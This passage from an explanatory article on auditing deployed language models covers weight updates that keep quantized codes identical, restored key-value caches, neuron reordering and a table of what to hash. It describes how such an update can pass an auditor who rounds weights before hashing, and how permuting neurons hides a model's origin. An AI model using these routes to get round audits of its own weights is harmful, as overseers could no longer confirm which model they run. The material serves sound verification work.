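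The operator stores the update's two thin matrices outside the 4-bit file, in a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 GB for models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, and the server combines them with the released weights. An auditor who hashes every file the server loads would find the update, as would one who hashes the weights in memory without rounding them. But an auditor who first rounds those weights to 4 bits under the released scales would get a match.

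Merging an ordinary adapter into the weights usually changes some of the codes, but a CellFill update can be merged without changing any of them, which makes it harder to detect from the codes alone.

### What the updated models learned

The researchers trained nine 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models on 291 facts, including drug approvals, race results and lottery draws. After training, the models answered 83–99% of 507 questions about these facts correctly. The researchers had tested six of the versions before training, and none had scored above 1.7%.

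After each update, they rounded every weight that the method was allowed to change and compared its code with the released one. For the 27-billion-parameter model, all 24.35 billion codes matched. Of 184 recorded checks, 178 found no differences. Four of the other six were control runs without the limit on movement, and three of those each moved more than 7.5 million weights out of their intervals. In each of the remaining two checks, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its interval on the sixth consecutive update, after earlier updates had used up much of the available room.

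An earlier failure with an 8-billion-parameter model isn't counted among those six. The program had stored the released values in fp16, which is too coarse for blocks with extremely small scales. When the researchers repeated the calculation, 37,443 of 6.9 billion weights got the wrong code. Storing the values in fp32 eliminated the errors, but to save memory, the researchers kept fp16 and froze the 272,192 weights in the affected blocks.

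The guarantee also depends on using the released scales. When the researchers moved a model's weights randomly within their intervals and calculated new scales with a standard quantizer, 42.4% of the codes changed.

A model can lose all its ability and still have matching codes. In one run, the researchers trained an adapter for Qwen3-4B at too high a learning rate, then moved every weight to the nearest allowed point in its interval. All the codes matched the released model's, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 3.2 million, compared with 9.33 for the original.

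*In-Cell Learning* states that "certification does not transfer" to an updated model, because that model computes a different function from the one people tested. The paper makes the narrower claim that the operator can remove the update and recover exactly the certified model. An auditor who relies on tests of the release should therefore confirm that the server is running the release without an update.

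### Restored context

A language model keeps a cache of its calculations on the text so far. For each token, every attention layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a new token, it uses the keys to compute an attention weight for each earlier token, then takes a weighted average of the values. Suppose two earlier tokens have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and 0, so the average is 3. If someone replaces the stored 4 with −4, the average becomes −3, although every parameter is the same.

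Servers often save this key-value (KV) cache so that they don't have to process a long text again. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) describes when restoring a cache is equivalent to rereading the text. This requires the same weights, tokens, token positions, settings for encoding positions, and rules for which tokens can refer to which, as well as an unaltered cache. Even then, restoring and rereading are identical only in ideal arithmetic, because of the rounding differences discussed under replay.

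*Byte-Exact KV-State Grafting Turns a Frozen Small Model into a Verified-Knowledge Flywheel* (2026) measures how much a restored cache can change a frozen model's answers. In its best ordinary configuration, the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-4-12B solved 24 of 30 problems (80.0%) from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It was confident about 22 of these answers. For the remaining eight problems, the researchers used extra computation to find solutions, checked them by running programs, and saved the model's cache of the solutions. With this 441 MB cache restored, the model solved six of the eight. Together with the 22 confident answers, this brought the total to 28 of 30 (93.3%).

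This is like an open-book exam in which the book contains the answers. To better test whether the model could apply the stored methods, the researchers changed the numbers in seven of the problems, and it solved five. They also built a much larger store of 88 caches, each containing a different number for the model to find. When the server had loaded the first cache, the model gave a wrong answer when asked for the number in the last one. The answer therefore depends on which cache the server selects as well as on what the store contains. The software is proprietary, so outsiders can recheck the scoring against published hashes but can't repeat the experiments.

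Ordinary text in the prompt can have an even larger effect. In another test from *In-Cell Learning*, the released Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 15.7% of 2,000 obscure questions without help, and 98.4% when the prompt included sentences that stated the answers. A service that searches a collection of documents for text to add to the prompt can therefore give different answers whenever someone edits the collection.

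To identify a saved cache, an auditor needs to know more than which model produced it. *Working Around the Compute Ceiling* (2026) describes a system that labels each cache with a fingerprint of the exact input, the model and the customer. If a cache fails a check on loading, the server recomputes it. The system in *Stateful Operator Abstraction with Zero-Copy Distributed KV Cache Orchestration for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) also records the tokenizer's configuration, the token positions, and whether the cache was computed directly from a text or made by copying or combining other caches.

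A fingerprint of the input shows which text a cache is supposed to represent, but someone could attach the right fingerprint to the wrong numbers. A digest of the cached numbers would expose later changes to them, but to check that they were right originally, the auditor has to process the text again. In the grafting experiments, restoring the cache and recomputing it produced output scores with the same SHA-256 digest in all five trials, with deterministic settings and the text in its original position.

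### Different weights, same function

The converse is also possible: the weights can change while the model's function stays the same, as when someone shuffles neurons to hide a model's origin. Consider the two-layer network again, with

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of $W_1$ contains the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, and the matching entry of $W_2$ is its outgoing weight. Swapping the two neurons together with their connections gives

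$$W_1' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2' = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(1, 1)$, the original hidden values are $(3, 1)$ and the output is $3 \times 3 + 5 \times 1 = 14$. After the swap, the hidden values are $(1, 3)$ and the output is $5 \times 1 + 3 \times 3 = 14$. The outputs match for every input because the swap changes only the order of the neurons, and each neuron keeps its own connections. But the bytes of both matrices change, so their digests change too.

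The number of ways to order the neurons in a hidden layer of 4,096 has more than 13,000 digits. In a layer that large, reordering the neurons can change how the program adds up the numbers, so rounding may make the outputs differ slightly.

Rescaling has a similar effect. Since $g$ only replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output the same. For example, the first neuron's incoming weights could change from $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 4)$ and its outgoing weight from 3 to 1.5.

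A developer who has only reordered the neurons can give the auditor the new order. The auditor can then undo the reordering and compare the digests. This recovers the original weights exactly because moving numbers involves no rounding.

A more common reason for a mismatch is re-saving the model, which can change the header and number format as described earlier. Converting bf16 weights to fp32 keeps their values, but the outputs can still change slightly if the server also starts calculating in fp32, which rounds less.

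Quantization changes most of the values, so digests can't match a quantized model's main matrices to the original's. But quantizers usually leave some tensors unchanged. *In-Cell Learning* compared these tensors in several published models. In a 4-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B from the publisher unsloth, the embedding and all 113 normalization tensors were bit-identical to those of the base model. The corresponding tensors in Red Hat's versions were different, which suggested that Red Hat had started from models that had been trained further. Digests of the unquantized tensors would have shown the same difference.

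### Defects that were there at the start

A matching digest shows that a file hasn't changed since someone first hashed it, so any faults it had then are still there. If a developer hashes a model that already gives dangerous advice in response to a certain phrase, every later copy can match the digest and give the same advice.

The published 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 has a less serious fault. Each block's scale should be the largest absolute value in that block, so it should never be negative. But 15,903 of the scales are negative because the quantizer also compressed the scales and lost too much precision. When the server restores the weights in these blocks, they have the wrong sign. These weights are all close to zero, so the effect is probably small, but the error remains even when the file's hash matches.

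The auditor therefore has to test the model when taking the first digest, and should hash the test questions and the scoring program as well. *In-Cell Learning* hashes the files of one of its test sets, so the software stops if a file changes. One draft gave a merged LoRA adapter a score of 84.9% and CellFill 74.0%, but the CellFill score came from an older version of the scoring program and a single run. With the same program and three runs each, the scores were 90.9% and 93.3%, too close to separate the methods.

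### What to hash

Checking that a model's behaviour hasn't changed requires a digest of every component that can affect that behaviour. The record should mark any absent component as absent. Otherwise, a missing entry for adapters could mean either that the server uses none or that nobody checked.

Even if every digest matches, the model can give different answers unless execution is deterministic, and the auditor needs attestation to show that the server is using the components in the record.

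| Component | What to hash | What a match supports |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Every tensor, including quantized codes and their scales | The stored parameters are the same |
| Weights in use | The tensors in memory after loading and any updates | The server calculates with the same values |
| Added parameters | Adapters, CellFill updates and correction tables | The server has the same additions available |
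| Computation graph | Operations, connections and constants | The model performs the same operations in the same order |
| Tokenizer | Vocabulary, splitting rules and padding settings | The same text gives the same tokens |
| Prompt template | Markers and standing instructions | The server puts the same text around each message |
| Configuration | Model settings, length limits and rules for picking words | The server uses the same settings |
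| Cached context | Source tokens, their positions and the cached numbers | The server restores the same context |
| Searchable documents | The documents and the search index | The server searches the same material |
| Serving code | The program and its libraries | The same software handles each request |
| Tests | Questions and the scoring program | Later scores are comparable with the first ones |
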